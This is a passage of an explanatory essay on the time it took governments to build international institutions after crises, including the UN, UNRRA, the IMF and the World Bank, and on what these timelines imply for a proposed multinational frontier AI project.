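# How long it has taken to build international institutions after a crisis, and what this implies for a joint frontier AI project

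## The stages between a crisis and a working institution

Governments set up international institutions to do jobs together, such as lending to countries that have run out of foreign currency or inspecting nuclear plants. They have founded many of these institutions after a disaster. The United Nations came out of the Second World War, and the Financial Stability Board, through which the large economies coordinate their financial regulators, came out of the 2008 banking crisis. Some institutions were at work within weeks, and others took more than a decade. If governments decided to build another after a new crisis, how many months would pass before it started work?

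The answer matters to people who have proposed a joint frontier AI project, a single project run by several states to develop the most capable AI systems. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes one with nine founding countries. Some supporters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, within a few years. If founding the project took ten years, a company or a single state might well build AGI first.

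### Five dates

People measure the time it takes to build an institution from different starting points and to different end points. A minister may count from the summit to the signing ceremony, while someone who needs the new body's help counts from the disaster until help arrives.

Five dates mark the path from a crisis to a working institution. In an invented example, malicious software shuts down container ports in a dozen countries on 1 March 2030. Governments respond by creating an agency whose inspectors can enter any port and examine its computers.

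| Date | Meaning | The port agency | Months since the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event, or the latest plausible event, that began the crisis | 1 March 2030: the ports shut down | 0 |
| Commitment | The first public decision by governments to create the body | 1 June 2030: leaders announce the agency at a summit | 3 |
| Founding text | The charter, treaty, resolution or articles of association, once its wording is final | 1 September 2031: a conference adopts the treaty | 18 |
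| Legal start | The day on which the body begins to exist in law | 1 March 2033: the treaty enters into force | 36 |
| First operation | The first use of the power that governments created the body to have | 1 September 2033: inspectors enter a port | 42 |

The lead time, measured from the trigger to first operation, was 42 months in this case. Counting from the summit to the treaty's adoption gives 15 months.

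An institution reaches first operation only when it begins the work it was created to do. In the spring of 2033 the port agency could appoint a director, rent offices and hold a general meeting without reaching this stage, because governments created it to inspect ports. A lender reaches it by making its first loan. The legal start depends on the form that governments choose. It is the date when a treaty enters into force, when the responsible body adopts a resolution, or when founders incorporate a company. The stages need not occur in the order of the table, since a body can sometimes begin work before its treaty is in force.

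### How a treaty comes to bind states

In the invented case, eighteen months pass after the negotiators finish, from September 2031 to March 2033. The delay arises because each state has to consent to a treaty separately. The commentary on *Article 36* of the UN Watercourses Convention, a 1997 treaty about shared rivers, compares an international agreement to a contract. A treaty is in force only for the states that have consented to it, whereas a national law applies to everyone it addresses.

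The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, describes the steps. Negotiation ends when delegates adopt the text by consensus or by a vote. If the conference has not agreed on a voting rule, adoption requires two-thirds of the states present and voting. The wording is then final, so the founding-text date is the date of adoption. Adoption does not yet oblige any state to carry out the treaty's main provisions.

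Signature usually comes next. In most modern treaties, it indicates that a state intends to consent to be bound later. From then on, the state must not act in a way that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it no longer means to join. States could agree that signature alone binds them, which would remove the separate consent stage. They often do so in treaties between two countries but rarely in treaties among many.

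Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. It comes after signature so that the government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires before it takes on the obligation. In many countries, approval requires a vote in parliament, whose timetable the foreign ministry does not control. The government then deposits a document with the treaty's depositary, which keeps the original treaty and counts the consents. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties.

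Even a state that has ratified a treaty may have to wait for it to take effect, because most treaties have an entry-into-force threshold, a number or list of ratifications required before the treaty binds anyone. Until the treaty enters into force, lawyers call the state a contracting state rather than a party. The watercourses treaty needed 35 ratifications and entered into force on the ninetieth day after the thirty-fifth. The port agency's treaty has the same rule with a threshold of 30. The thirtieth government deposits its ratification on 1 December 2032, so the treaty enters into force ninety days later, on 1 March 2033.

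The number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force varies widely. A 1956 convention against slavery needed two, the 2003 tobacco convention forty, and the statute of the International Criminal Court sixty. A high number ensures broad support from the first day but lengthens the wait. Treaties normally take effect thirty days to twelve months after the last required ratification, which gives states time to legislate and the depositary time to notify them. If a treaty has no rule on entry into force, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires every negotiating state to consent. According to the United Nations, this default has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve.

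Which states ratify a treaty can matter more than how many do. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. This requirement is sensible, since a test ban without the countries able to build bombs would be worth little, but it lets each country on the list hold up the treaty for everyone. The handbook lists such conditions among the factors that normally delay entry into force.

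Some treaties take effect only once enough funding is committed. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 required ratification by governments that had promised at least 75 per cent of the total aid. The statutes of an international centre for genetic engineering required ratification by 24 states, including the host, and those states had to be satisfied that the centre would have enough funds before it could begin. The founders of a joint AI project would have good reason to copy such clauses because its computing bills would be very large, but the clauses would give the main funders a veto over the starting date.

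### Ways to shorten the path

Governments that need to act quickly have several options. The closest to an ordinary treaty is provisional application, in which states agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), from the UN's expert body on the development of international law, gives urgency as a typical reason for doing so. Provisional application can begin within days. The European Union and the United Kingdom concluded their trade and cooperation agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021, while the remaining approvals went ahead. Some commodity agreements never entered into force, and their members kept applying them provisionally even past the original expiry date.

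A treaty that states apply provisionally binds them unless they have agreed otherwise, but it is easier to leave than one they have ratified. A state can normally end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, while a state that has ratified can generally withdraw only on the terms of the treaty or of general treaty law. A government might accept the risk of a partner leaving a tariff agreement, but not a project in which partners share secrets and pay for data centres years in advance. The International Law Commission also warns that provisional application is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures". It may save little time where a constitution requires a parliamentary vote before the government takes on an obligation of this kind.

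A state may be able to apply a treaty provisionally even if the text has no clause allowing this. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no such clause, it declared that it would apply the convention provisionally until it entered into force for Syria. The organisation that administers the convention passed the declaration on to the member states, and none objected. The Commission's guideline is stricter and requires the other states to accept such a declaration expressly, so silence is not enough.

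A preparatory commission is meant to shorten a different part of the delay. It is a temporary body that hires staff, writes rules and finds premises while governments collect ratifications, so that the permanent institution has these in place when it starts. The best-known example is the commission for the test-ban treaty. According to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*, the signatory states created the commission on 19 November 1996, it met the next day, and its secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March 1997, just under four months after the founding resolution. The commission has since worked on a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories to detect nuclear explosions. Every state that signs the treaty becomes a member, and members pay annual dues.

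The treaty has still not entered into force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. This makes the test-ban organisation hard to fit to the five dates. Its stations already send data, some of which goes to tsunami warning centres, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections of suspected tests until the treaty enters into force. Whether it has begun operating therefore depends on whether one takes its job to be monitoring or inspection. A preparatory commission can evidently save years on construction and recruitment, but it cannot make up for missing ratifications.

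Founders can also sign a quick interim treaty first and a permanent one later. Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, did this. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, negotiations on its definitive agreements began in 1969 and the agreements took effect in 1973, while its satellites were already flying. The nine-country AI project borrows this approach. Under the draft treaty that Forethought attached to its 2026 note, the whole arrangement is interim, and definitive terms must follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is earlier. The note also argues for a small founding group because fewer countries will agree faster, though its author concedes that such a body would leave out most of the world's population.

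Governments can set up an informal body without a treaty. They announce it, usually at a summit, and adopt a charter that has political rather than legal force. No parliament has to ratify the charter and no ratification threshold applies, so the commitment, founding text and legal start can fall within weeks of one another. The Financial Stability Board began this way. However, members can ignore the body's recommendations without breaking any law, which matters more for an institution meant to hold money or compel inspections than for one that shares information.

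The last device is to have an existing institution take the decision. On 22 February 1993 the UN Security Council decided, in Resolution 808, that an international tribunal should prosecute war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The resolution did not specify how to create the tribunal, so the Council asked the Secretary-General for proposals, if possible within 60 days. In his reply, the *Report of the Secretary-General*, he compared a treaty with a decision by the Council itself. A treaty would have allowed a detailed examination of every issue and left each state free to stay out. But it would have taken "considerable time", and the states whose participation mattered might never have ratified it. He also advised against having the General Assembly, where all member states sit, review the tribunal's statute, because that would be incompatible with the urgency.

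He recommended instead that the Council create the tribunal itself under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the part that gives it binding powers against threats to peace. Such a decision obliges all states immediately. The Council established the tribunal by Resolution 827 on 25 May 1993, the date that United Nations (2000) gives in its record of a later Council meeting. Ninety-two days had passed since Resolution 808. (The tribunal then still needed judges, a prosecutor and suspects, so its first operation came later.)

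To use this route, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to international peace, and any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. Forethought thinks a coalition is more feasible than a project under the United Nations, partly because the Council could deadlock. In the Yugoslav case, the Secretary-General tied the tribunal's lifespan to the restoration of peace in the region, so the Council was not founding a permanent court. The Council can order states to hand over suspects, but the tribunal is no precedent for requisitioning the engineers, chips and many billions of dollars that an AI laboratory would need.

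### Which event starts the clock

The Yugoslav tribunal took 92 days to go from commitment to legal start. The time from the trigger depends on what counts as the trigger, and at least three choices are valid. The tribunal's jurisdiction covers crimes committed since 1991, about two years before its legal start. On 13 July 1992, ten months before the legal start, the Security Council reminded the warring parties that individuals would answer for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. The Council's own commission of experts reported mass killings and "ethnic cleansing" in a letter of 9 February 1993, fifteen weeks before the legal start.

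For other institutions, the time depends even more on where the count starts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was established less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in a December 1953 speech, and about twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Taking the latest plausible event as the trigger is a consistent method, but it makes every institution look as fast as the facts allow. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude from such figures that institution-building is slow, but concluding that it is fast requires checking what happened before the trigger. In the Yugoslav case, a good deal had happened by February 1993. The Council had passed several resolutions on the crimes, the experts had been collecting evidence for months, and France, Italy and a European security conference had supplied reports on how a tribunal might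 work.

An event counts as a trigger only in hindsight, because an institution followed it. Governments cannot know at the time whether an event will lead to a new institution, but they can prepare for the possibility. Forethought gives this argument for working out the details of an AI project now, in case some event suddenly changes political sentiment. Preparation also helps explain the historical figures. Lead times measured from a late trigger are often short partly because drafts already existed, so a government that starts without any should expect to take longer.

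## The United Nations, 1939 to 1946

American officials began planning a new world organisation four years before any group of governments promised to create one. That organisation became the United Nations, whose main task was to keep the peace. Its Security Council, which was responsible for this, dealt with its first dispute in January 1946, almost six and a half years after Germany invaded Poland.

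### A draft before a promise

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939. Eleven days later, two officers of the Council on Foreign Relations, a private American institute, visited the State Department to offer help. That year Leo Pasvolsky, a State Department official, began work on an international body for the post-war world. Little came of his work at first, according to *Research note on the UN Charter* by van der Merwe and Hadshar. Forethought published the note, which draws mainly on two histories. They spent about 20 hours on it, and no specialist has reviewed it.

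Serious work resumed in early 1942, when the department set up a subcommittee on international organisation. It met 45 times in nine months, and President Roosevelt had a preliminary draft in March 1943. Officials rewrote the draft repeatedly. By 29 December 1943 it contained the main parts of the later Charter: an assembly of all members, a secretariat, a court, and a small council to handle security, in which the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China each had a veto.

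Americans usually describe the Charter as their own work. Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that the other powers had accepted every essential point of the American draft. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think that British planners contributed more than this suggests. Their leaders were the diplomat Gladwyn Jebb and the historian Charles Webster, who wrote case studies of earlier agreements among great powers. Britain several times let Washington take the credit to keep American opinion favourable. The Soviet Union and China contributed very little.

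Governments were slower to commit themselves in public. In August 1941 Roosevelt and Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter, a statement of war aims that mentioned a future "wider and permanent system of general security". UN Chronicle's *The Story of the Charter* (2025), a reprint of a 1947 article, treats this as a commitment to found an organisation, which would date the commitment to before the United States entered the war. That reading seems too strong, since the two leaders looked forward to such a system without undertaking to build it. On 1 January 1942, 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations. They pledged their full resources to the war and agreed not to make a separate peace, but they did not promise a security system either.

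The first clear commitment came in Moscow on 30 October 1943, when the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, with China's ambassador, recognised "the necessity of establishing at the earliest practicable date" a general organisation for peace and security. The United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*, a chapter of its first yearbook, reproduces the text. The declaration did not describe the organisation's organs or powers, but the State Department had already been drafting both for more than a year.

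### Dumbarton Oaks, Yalta and San Francisco

On 8 February 1944 the State Department asked the British and Soviet governments to each write a paper on the framework of the new body and promised one of its own, according to a telegram to its ambassador in Moscow published by its Office of the Historian. At the end of May, after consulting a Senate committee, Secretary of State Cordell Hull announced that he was ready for talks, a New Zealand newspaper reported in "Peace and Security After War" (Papers Past). The Soviet Union, which was not at war with Japan, asked for two separate rounds so that it would not have to sit with China. The talks ran from 21 August to 7 October at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, and began a month after the Bretton Woods conference on international finance ended.

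The four governments published their proposals on 9 October, just over eleven months after the Moscow Declaration. The proposals described the main organs and their powers, but the governments had not agreed how the Security Council should vote. Roosevelt and Hull thought only heads of state or foreign ministers could settle this, according to the diary of Hull's deputy, Edward Stettinius, in the Office of the Historian papers. The question therefore stayed open for four months, until Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met at Yalta in February 1945 and accepted an American formula. They also called a conference in San Francisco for 25 April.

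France wanted to join the sponsors while keeping its right to propose amendments, but the Soviet government refused to change the wording of the invitations to allow this. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* shows that the Americans postponed the invitations from 1 March to 5 March. The invitations then went out without France as a sponsor.

Only governments that had signed the 1942 declaration and declared war on Germany or Japan by 1 March 1945 could attend the San Francisco conference. Eleven governments, including Turkey, Egypt and Chile, signed between 7 February and that date. The deadline gave them a reason to hurry, and the rule kept neutral countries out of the drafting of the Charter.

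The conference lasted two months, but substantive work did not start until 7 May because the delegates were waiting for the sponsors' joint amendments, according to the Office of the Historian's *Introductory note by the Editor*. They adopted the Charter unanimously seven weeks later, on 25 June, and signed it the next day. Twelve technical committees did the drafting, and the secretariat copied about half a million sheets of paper a day. Jurists from 44 countries had already met in Washington in April and prepared a draft statute for the court.

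Delegates changed little in the provisions on security. The four sponsors could block amendments from smaller states, and the veto survived objections. Delegates made larger changes elsewhere, adding a preamble, a declaration on colonies, and a trusteeship system to supervise some of them. They also made the Economic and Social Council a principal organ, gave the General Assembly broader powers, and added human rights to the list of purposes. The conference can fairly be described as settling the details of an American and British draft on the Security Council, but less so on the rest. Seven weeks were enough because the great powers had spent the fifteen months between Moscow and Yalta working on the part that divided them most.

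### The Senate and the veto

American planners had in mind the US Senate's rejection of the League of Nations after the First World War. President Woodrow Wilson had persuaded the Allies to create the League, but joining it required a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Senators resented being left out of the negotiations, and Republicans objected that the League would limit American sovereignty. The Senate voted three times to reject the treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the United Nations*, and the League went ahead without the United States.

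Roosevelt involved Congress early. The State Department shared a draft with members in early 1943, and the Republican Party endorsed American participation that September, according to *How was the United Nations formed after World War Two*, a republished State Department history. The House of Representatives voted for the idea on 21 September and the Senate on 5 November, six days after the Moscow Declaration. Two prominent Republicans, Senator Arthur Vandenberg and John Foster Dulles, had major roles in the negotiations. By mid-March 1945 Stettinius, now secretary of state, was sending Vandenberg's proposed amendments to the president.

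The State Department also ran its first big publicity campaign. It sent a pamphlet with the Dumbarton Oaks text to more than 1.25 million people and distributed a film about the plan. The share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43 per cent in December 1944 to 60 per cent by March 1945. Support for the San Francisco conference rose from 60 per cent after Roosevelt's January address to 80 per cent after Yalta. It is hard to know how much the campaign contributed to these increases, since the Yalta summit was front-page news during the same months.

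The veto also came partly from the Senate's history. Under the Yalta formula, the eleven-member Security Council needed seven votes to make a decision. Except on procedural matters, those seven had to include all five permanent members (the four sponsors and France). A country that was party to a dispute had to abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but a permanent member could still veto force or sanctions against itself.

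Every UN member has to carry out the Council's binding decisions, such as the rules on terrorism it imposed in 2001. Without a veto, a majority could have ordered the American or Soviet army into a war that its own government opposed. The four sponsors defended the veto in a joint statement in June 1945, printed at the time in Papers Past's *Voting Procedure*. They argued that the permanent members could not be expected to act on so serious a matter after a decision they had not supported.

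Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some form of veto was almost inevitable. Congress insisted on one, and Stalin would not have accepted an American veto without his own. They think France's seat was much less certain, because it came largely from Churchill's wish for another European power on the Council. The League had required all its members to agree, a rule Roosevelt had criticised as early as 1923, so the new arrangement left only five governments able to block a decision.

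The veto's drawbacks soon appeared. The Soviet Union cast the first veto on 16 February 1946, over a resolution on British and French troops in Syria and Lebanon. In December the General Assembly passed a resolution, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, asking the permanent members to ensure that their voting privilege did not impede the Council.

### Ratification and the first dispute

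President Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, asked the Senate to approve the Charter a week after the conference closed. The Senate did so on 28 July 1945, by 89 votes to 2, just over a month after the signing. The Charter would take effect once the five permanent members and a majority of the other 46 signatories, meaning at least 24, had ratified it. These conditions were met on 24 October, four months after the Charter was adopted.

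That threshold let each of five governments delay the Charter, as the test-ban treaty's list later let each of 44 delay that treaty. Unlike the 44, the five had written or approved the crucial provisions beforehand, and each stood to gain a permanent seat.

The founders signed the Charter and an agreement creating a preparatory commission on the same day. The commission's executive committee began work in London on 16 August, ten weeks before the Charter took effect, and the full commission finished its plans on 23 December. The General Assembly first met in London on 10 January 1946 and adopted the plans during that session. Its first resolution created the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

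The Security Council first met on 17 January 1946. Two days later Iran complained that the Soviet Union was interfering in its internal affairs through the troops it had stationed there. On 21 January the Soviet Union complained about British troops in Greece. On 30 January the Council noted that Iran and the Soviet Union were willing to negotiate and asked them to report the results. It issued no orders, but it had used its power to take up a dispute between two states, one of them a permanent member, so 30 January is a reasonable date for first operation.

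| Stage | Date | Months since the invasion of Poland (1 September 1939) | Months since Pearl Harbor (7 December 1941) | Months since the Moscow Declaration (30 October 1943) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 30 October 1943 | 50 | 23 | 0 |
| Founding text | 25 June 1945 | 70 | 43 | 20 |
| Legal start | 24 October 1945 | 74 | 47 | 24 |
| First operation | 30 January 1946 | 77 | 50 | 27 |

Pearl Harbor, the Japanese attack that brought the United States into the war, is the latest plausible trigger, and it gives a lead time of just over four years. Serious planning began in the weeks after it. Counting from the Moscow Declaration gives 27 months but leaves out the subcommittee's 45 meetings. Counting from Japan's surrender in September 1945 gives only five months, but by then the Charter was already waiting for its last ratifications.

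### The armed forces that never arrived

The Council was supposed to have troops under Article 43 of the Charter, in which members promised to make armed forces available to it on terms to be settled in later agreements. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, was to advise on the use of these forces and direct them. The drafters at Dumbarton Oaks expected a delay before such agreements took effect, so they proposed that the four powers consult in the meantime on any joint action needed.

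In April 1946 four of the committee's five members put forward principles for the Article 43 agreements. The US delegate, who still hoped for rapid progress, told the General Assembly later that year that the Soviet Union had submitted its views only in September. By 1948 the Cold War had made the committee effectively defunct, and no state has ever concluded an agreement. If the test is the power to enforce peace with its own forces, the United Nations has not reached first operation in eight decades.

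The founders agreed in 1945 that the Council should have forces, but they put off deciding how many each country would supply and where it would station them. Those questions required the most trust between the great powers, which had much less reason to compromise once the war had ended. Putting them off probably sped up agreement on the Charter but kept the Charter's strongest provision from taking effect.

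### The relief administration of 1943

Another wartime body, the UN Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), legally existed almost two years before the United Nations did. Representatives of 44 nations signed the agreement creating it at the White House on 9 November 1943, ten days after the Moscow Declaration. Its council met the next day in Atlantic City. UNRRA's job was to bring food, clothing and medical supplies to countries freed from occupation, help repair their farms and industries, and care for people the war had displaced.

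The agreement took effect for each government on the day it signed, unless that government specified otherwise, so no set number of ratifications was needed. Treaties with many members rarely take effect on signature alone. For the United States it was an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Governments could accept this because the agreement required each member to contribute only as far as its own constitutional bodies authorised. Legislatures still had to consent, but they did so through the budget. The US Congress authorised up to 1.35 billion dollars in March 1944, by ordinary majorities. In May, UNRRA took over refugee camps in the Middle East, six months after the signing and 29 months after Pearl Harbor, compared with 50 months for the Security Council.

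It was a large operation despite its loose legal basis. *1945's Forgotten Insight* (Plesch and Weiss, 2015) puts its spending at 1 per cent of its members' gross domestic product in the years just after the war, and calls it the world's largest post-conflict aid body to date. Plesch and Weiss think historians neglect such wartime agencies, and that such cooperation helped the Allies to win because it kept the alliance together and gave people a reason to fight. In *1945's Lesson* (2015), they conclude that fear of conquest can push states into real cooperation, and they hope governments could learn to act without a comparable disaster. Their evidence supports the claim about fear better than the hope, since every agency they describe came out of the war.

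UNRRA was also temporary, had only one job, and could not order its members to do anything. A president could join such a body on his own signature. He could hardly have joined the United Nations that way, because its Charter obliged the United States to carry out the Security Council's decisions, especially after the Senate had refused to join the League.

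## The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, 1941 to 1947

The International Monetary Fund (IMF, or the Fund) sells foreign currency to governments that are short of it, and the World Bank lends for reconstruction and development. The US Treasury planned both during the same years that the relief administration and the United Nations were being planned. Delegates from 44 countries settled the two charters in three weeks at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. The United States joined both institutions through an ordinary act of both houses of Congress, whereas it joined the relief administration on the president's signature and the United Nations by a vote of the Senate. Neither the Fund nor the Bank lent any money until May 1947, almost three years after the conference.

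### Two ways to date the crisis

The older of two possible triggers is the collapse of currencies and trade in the 1930s. Governments devalued to make their exports cheaper, raised tariffs and rationed foreign exchange, and other governments retaliated. A reasonable date for this trigger is 21 September 1931, when Britain left the gold standard. The IMF's official history goes back further, to the Paris peace conference of 1919, which paid little attention to economics. The United States, Britain and France reached an agreement on exchange rates in 1936 but created no institution to run it.

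The later trigger is the war. In November 1940 Britain's Ministry of Information asked the economist John Maynard Keynes to answer German propaganda about a "New Order" in Europe. His first draft circulated in the British Treasury on 8 September 1941, according to IMF (1996), a volume of documents. Harry Dexter White, who became the US Treasury's chief planner for the post-war economy, sent an outline of his plan to Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau on 30 December 1941, three weeks after Pearl Harbor. A colleague later remembered seeing an outline in the summer or early autumn of 1941. So at least one plan, and perhaps both, existed before Pearl Harbor, the latest plausible trigger.

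The IMF's historians think that Keynes and White cared more about rebuilding trade after the war than about preventing another Depression, which supports treating the war as the trigger. But White had been urging the US Treasury to seek a currency agreement since 1935, and both men's drafts cited the tariffs and devaluations of the interwar years, so the count of years can't leave out the 1930s entirely.

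### What Keynes wanted and what Washington refused

Keynes proposed an International Clearing Union, which would work like a bank that offers overdrafts. A country that imported more than it exported would run up a debt to the union in a new international currency called bancor, and a country with a surplus would build up a matching credit. Countries would not have to pay anything in beforehand, because the surplus countries' credits would finance the others' debts. The union would charge creditors as well as debtors once their balances grew large, so that both had a reason to reduce them.

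White's stabilisation fund was a pool into which each member paid gold and its own currency, up to a fixed quota. A member short of dollars could buy some from the pool with its own currency, within limits, and had to buy that currency back later.

The Americans rejected Keynes's clearing union because it set no specific limit on what they might have to lend. *The Bretton Woods Debates* (Mikesell 1994), a memoir by an economist who worked under White, gives the Treasury's calculation. Keynes suggested overdraft limits of 75 per cent of pre-war trade, or about 38 billion dollars in all. The American share was 8 billion, so the other members could have borrowed 30 billion between them, all of it from the United States in the worst case. Under the final agreement, the American contribution to the Fund was 2.75 billion.

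Defenders of the clearing union thought this worst case unrealistic. Other countries would have surpluses too, the United States could restrain its own exports, and the union's board could act against heavy borrowers. These were fair points, and Mikesell himself considers the Keynes plan technically better in several respects, but they did not help with Congress, where the idea of a clearing union was foreign. Keynes then tried to turn White's unit of account, the unitas, into a real currency that members could draw and spend anywhere. White refused, arguing that this would introduce the clearing union indirectly.

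The American negotiators made concessions, but they would not negotiate on the clearing principle. One clause let the Fund declare a currency scarce, which critics in Congress feared would legitimise discrimination against American goods. Members could change their exchange rates by up to 10 per cent without the Fund objecting, and they could keep their currency controls during a transition after the war. *Why White, Not Keynes?* (Boughton, 2002) concludes that the Fund's design follows the American plan much more closely than the British one, and that American economic strength was not the only reason.

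### Three years of drafting, three weeks of conference

White wanted an international conference in 1942, but Roosevelt did not see the plan until May and wanted his own officials to study it before it went abroad. A committee drawn from several departments then reviewed it, and in July Dean Acheson of the State Department insisted on talks with Britain before any conference. White caused part of the delay himself, because his first draft gave the Fund and the Bank powers over tariffs, raw materials and food relief. Other departments regarded these as their business, and he had to drop them.

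Formal talks with the British began in the spring of 1943. By then newspapers had descriptions of both plans, so the Americans published White's on 7 April and the British published Keynes's the next day. Experts from nineteen countries discussed them in Washington in June. The British and Americans narrowed their differences over the following months, mostly in the Americans' favour, and in April 1944 the experts published a joint statement of principles for the Fund. According to HistoryDraft, a history website, the statement came out on 21 April and the Americans issued invitations to a conference on 25 May.

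The statement is the closest thing to a commitment, although it came from experts and did not cover the Bank. A stricter reader could date the commitment to the end of the conference. Either way, governments publicly promised a Fund only after most of the work was done, just as the State Department had drafted plans for a world organisation before the Moscow Declaration.

Delegates from seventeen countries met in Atlantic City in the second half of June to prepare the conference. They considered about seventy proposed amendments on the Fund and, for the first time, gave the Bank serious attention. The British and others had drafted a new plan for the Bank on the ship across the Atlantic. Under this plan, it would keep 80 per cent of its capital uncalled as a guarantee for its debts. Schuler and Canning, in *Just Before Bretton Woods*, think that without the Atlantic City text the Bank might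 never have existed.

The Bretton Woods conference ran from 1 to 22 July 1944. Keynes had wanted to keep most countries out of the negotiations, fearing a "most monstrous monkey house", but White insisted on inviting the Allies. Mikesell, who was there, describes a drafting meeting at which American technicians kept unwelcome proposals out of the text.

The main dispute was over quotas, which determined each country's contribution, borrowing rights and votes. White told Mikesell not to reveal the formula behind them. Pierre Mendès France, who led the French delegation, was furious to learn that France ranked below China. Morgenthau told him that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place. The delegates still finished in three weeks because nobody reopened the Fund's design.

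### A threshold counted in money

The agreement took effect seventeen months after the conference, once governments holding 65 per cent of the quotas had signed it and deposited their acceptances. The quotas, listed in U.S. Statutes at Large's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), totalled 8.8 billion dollars. The United States held 31 per cent, so the agreement could have taken effect without it only if governments holding nearly all the remaining quotas had accepted.

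Under its rules, the Fund could start without the United States, but the other countries' quotas exceeded the required total by only 330 million dollars. Britain, the Soviet Union, China, France and India each had a larger quota than that, so the agreement would have failed if any of the five had stayed out as well. The Soviet Union did stay out. Without it and the United States, the other countries held only 55 per cent of the quotas, which was too little. A Fund without dollars would also have been of little use to countries that wanted to buy American goods.

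So the other countries waited for Congress. The American Bankers Association thought the Fund premature or undesirable, and Senator Robert Taft said that lending to poor and unstable countries meant "pouring money down a rat hole". The Treasury sent officials around the country to build support, including Mikesell, who went on two coast-to-coast tours. He admits that they made "unrealistic promises" that stable currencies would prevent a third world war. Congress passed the Bretton Woods Agreements Act, which is dated 31 July 1945, three days after the Senate approved the UN Charter. Mikesell attributes the vote to party loyalty and the link with peace, and doubts that many legislators believed the economic arguments.

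Most of the remaining five months were spent waiting for Britain. Its Parliament was unlikely to approve the agreement without an American loan, because Britain could normally buy only 325 million dollars a year from the Fund, a quarter of its quota. Talks opened on 13 September 1945 and ended in December with a loan of 3.75 billion dollars at 2 per cent interest. On 18 December Keynes defended the terms in the House of Lords.

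The agreement also had a deadline of 31 December 1945, when signature closed. If it was not in force by then, the United States had to return the money that members had paid towards the Fund's expenses. Only Ethiopia deposited its acceptance before the United States, which did so on 20 December. Twenty-seven more governments followed between 26 and 31 December. According to IMF (1998), the Fund came into existence on 27 December, with signatures from 29 governments that held 80 per cent of the quotas. Some of them had not yet deposited their acceptances. Those that had completed both steps held about 77 per cent, and without Britain they would have held 62 per cent, too little to bring the agreement into force.

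The Soviet delegates negotiated hard at Bretton Woods, secured a quota of 1.2 billion dollars, the third largest, and signed the conference's final act. Stalin then refused to ratify the agreement. The IMF's historians think he feared that the West would control the Fund, while Mikesell attributes the refusal to a general retreat from dealings with capitalist countries. A Soviet refusal would have stopped the UN Charter, but the Fund went ahead without the Soviet share, which was 14 per cent of the quotas.

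### Sixteen months to the first loan

The governors of the Fund and the Bank held their first meetings in Savannah, Georgia, from 8 to 18 March 1946. They put both headquarters in Washington and elected executive directors. Keynes wanted international civil servants to run the Fund, with directors who met occasionally, but the Americans secured full-time directors representing governments.

Before the Fund could sell any currency, it had to agree an official exchange rate with each member, and members holding 65 per cent of the quotas had to pay their subscriptions. The Fund asked for the rates on 12 September 1946, accepted those of 32 members on 18 December and opened for business on 1 March 1947, according to its annual report that year. It had about 100 staff at the time of its first annual meeting in the autumn of 1946 and 355 by June 1947.

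France was the first customer of both institutions. It drew on the Fund on 8 May 1947. A newspaper report that month, Grey River Argus' *World Bank Grants Dollars for France and Netherlands* (1947), gave the sum as 25 million dollars. On 9 May the Bank signed a loan of 250 million dollars, which France spent mostly on goods and equipment for its recovery, according to the World Bank. The loan ran for 30 years at 4.25 per cent interest. It was still the largest the Bank had made when World Bank (1963) announced that France's central bank had bought the last part the Bank still held.

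| Stage of the Fund | Date | Months since Britain left gold (21 September 1931) | Months since Pearl Harbor (7 December 1941) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 21 April 1944 | 151 | 28 |
| Founding text | 22 July 1944 | 154 | 31 |
| Legal start | 27 December 1945 | 171 | 49 |
| First operation | 8 May 1947 | 188 | 65 |

The lead time is almost sixteen years from the first trigger and five years and five months from the second. The Fund's text was ready eleven months before the United Nations Charter but took effect two months after it, and the Fund began work fifteen months after the Security Council. The United Nations had a preparatory commission at work before its Charter took effect, whereas the Fund's members were to appoint governors and call a first meeting only after entry into force. Setting exchange rates, which required figures from economies wrecked by the war, then took most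 of another year.

### Open, but not yet doing its job

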